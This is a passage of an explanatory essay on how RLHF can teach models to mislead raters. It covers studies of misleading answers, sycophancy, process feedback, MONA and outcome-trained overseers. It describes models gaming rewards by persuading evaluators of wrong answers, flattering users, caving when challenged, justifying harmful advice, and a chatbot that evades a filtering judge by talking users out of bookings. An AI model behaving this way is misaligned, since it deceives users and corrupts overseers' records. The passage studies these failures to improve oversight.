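The chatbot's written reasoning was also unreliable as a warning. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the researchers had not trained the chatbot on any written reasoning.

The study involved no real users, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. Conversations of up to ten steps produced no more harm than short ones, apparently because training became unstable. The researchers point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

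### Wrong answers that look right

Paid raters can still be fooled as a group. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes each.

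Evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, though correctness barely improved. The table shows how often they approved outputs on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
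| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, for example, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own quick tests, which those programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind this result, which had until then looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage at all. If the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can do little except make the model's arguments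 more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference reward with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, and the choice of model may have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate and meant to reflect realistic human evaluation.

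The figures in the table are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they suggest what happens when a task is too hard for the model and the rater can't check its work. Some of the tasks people most want to oversee are like this. Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward for correct answers, and those models misled people far less often. That result favors outcome-based training wherever the outcome is easy to record accurately.

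### Agreement as a reward

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They note that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users is one example.

Research from 2026 has looked more closely at how such behavior grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects bias in preference data to a tilt in the reward and then to a drift in the model's behavior. A standard result in the theory of RLHF shows how large the drift can be. If training maximizes the reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, the best possible model gives each answer y a probability

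π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the original model flatters the user in 20% of replies, and 62% of raters prefer flattery to an honest reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flattery then has a reward advantage of 0.5. The trained model flatters 40% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to flatter almost all the time, even when the training software works correctly.

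Sycophancy can also make oversight records inaccurate. An overseer may check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the model may treat the question itself as evidence that its answer was wrong, so an observer can't tell a genuine correction from giving in. If the original answer was right, the overseer may record that she corrected a mistake when her question actually caused it. The paper suggests training models to keep their answers when their confidence is high, and making clear in each challenge whether the person is reporting an error or stating a preference.

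### Rewarding approved steps

Developers could instead reward a model for taking good steps, whatever the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two approaches. Process feedback checks the reasoning, while outcome feedback checks only the final answer and so can reward a solution containing two mistakes that cancel out.

Outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right, and needed less labeling. Process feedback, or an approximation of it, helped to get the reasoning right as well. The researchers generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, much of the work that needs oversight calls for process feedback.

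Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for later rewards:

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where γ discounts the future. Under MONA it gets credit only for

r_t + a_t,

where a_t is an overseer's approval, based on a forecast of where the action will lead. The overseer looks ahead, but the training doesn't pass later results back to the action.

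Suppose the shop's agent first writes tests for a payment change and then writes the change itself. Its code passes thorough tests half the time and weak tests every time. Ordinary training rewards writing weak tests because the code then passes. Under MONA, an engineer who reads the tests might give the thorough ones 0.8 and the weak ones 0.4, so training favors the thorough ones. She doesn't need to know that weak tests would make the next step easier to pass.

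Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a programming task of this kind, on loan applications and in a simple grid world. They found that MONA could prevent multi-step tricks that ordinary reinforcement learning produced.

However, the agent also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. If her forecast of every option's value is within ε of the truth, the option she rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because she may overrate her choice by up to ε and underrate the best option by up to ε. ε may be small for familiar code but large for an unusual design that would prevent failures next year. Outcome-based training might have discovered that design by trial and error.

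MONA also does not prevent deception within a single step. An overseer who believes a chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K resolution will approve it, just as the customer would. MONA relies on foresight feedback, so its safety depends on how good the overseer's foresight is.

### Outcomes for the overseer only

Scoring overseers against outcomes is one way to improve their foresight. A developer could use outcomes to audit and teach the overseers, but reward the model only for the overseers' approval. The engineer would learn from the 140 double charges and stop approving changes that resend a charge unsafely, and the agent's reward would never depend on the complaint count.

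This division weakens the agent's incentive to influence the record but doesn't remove it. Suppose the overseer is a model that learns to predict complaints. Changes with reworded receipts lead to fewer complaints, so the overseer starts to rate them more highly. The agent, rewarded for approval, then writes more of them. If the overseer learns to predict M perfectly, its approval equals the expected value of O + E, and the agent has the same incentive as before, delayed by one round of overseer training.

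The delay is still useful because the agent can exploit the record only if the overseer favors the misleading step itself, which gives people a chance to notice. A human engineer who saw that vague receipts reduced complaints would probably guess why. An overseer model trained only to predict complaints might miss the reason, and an engineer whose bonus depended on the complaint count might choose to ignore it.

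Williams, Carroll and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training can favor harmful behavior that a judge misses. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from a chatbot's training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed. The judge had not learned from outcomes, so the experiment doesn't test the compromise directly. An overseer trained on outcomes might miss less at first, but it could also learn new errors from records that the model had influenced.

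Developers can limit the leak by choosing which outcomes the overseer learns from. The shop could use the bank's settlement file, staged tests with known faults, and accidents from before it had an agent. It could also reserve some outcomes for auditing and never train an overseer or an agent on them.

Even those outcomes can become a target if the shop uses them to choose between agents. Suppose it trains ten versions, audits each and keeps the one with the best result. If true quality and measurement error vary equally and independently among the versions, on average half of the winner's lead is error. A second audit with new records would expose error that came from luck, but a version that scored well by influencing the records might do so again.
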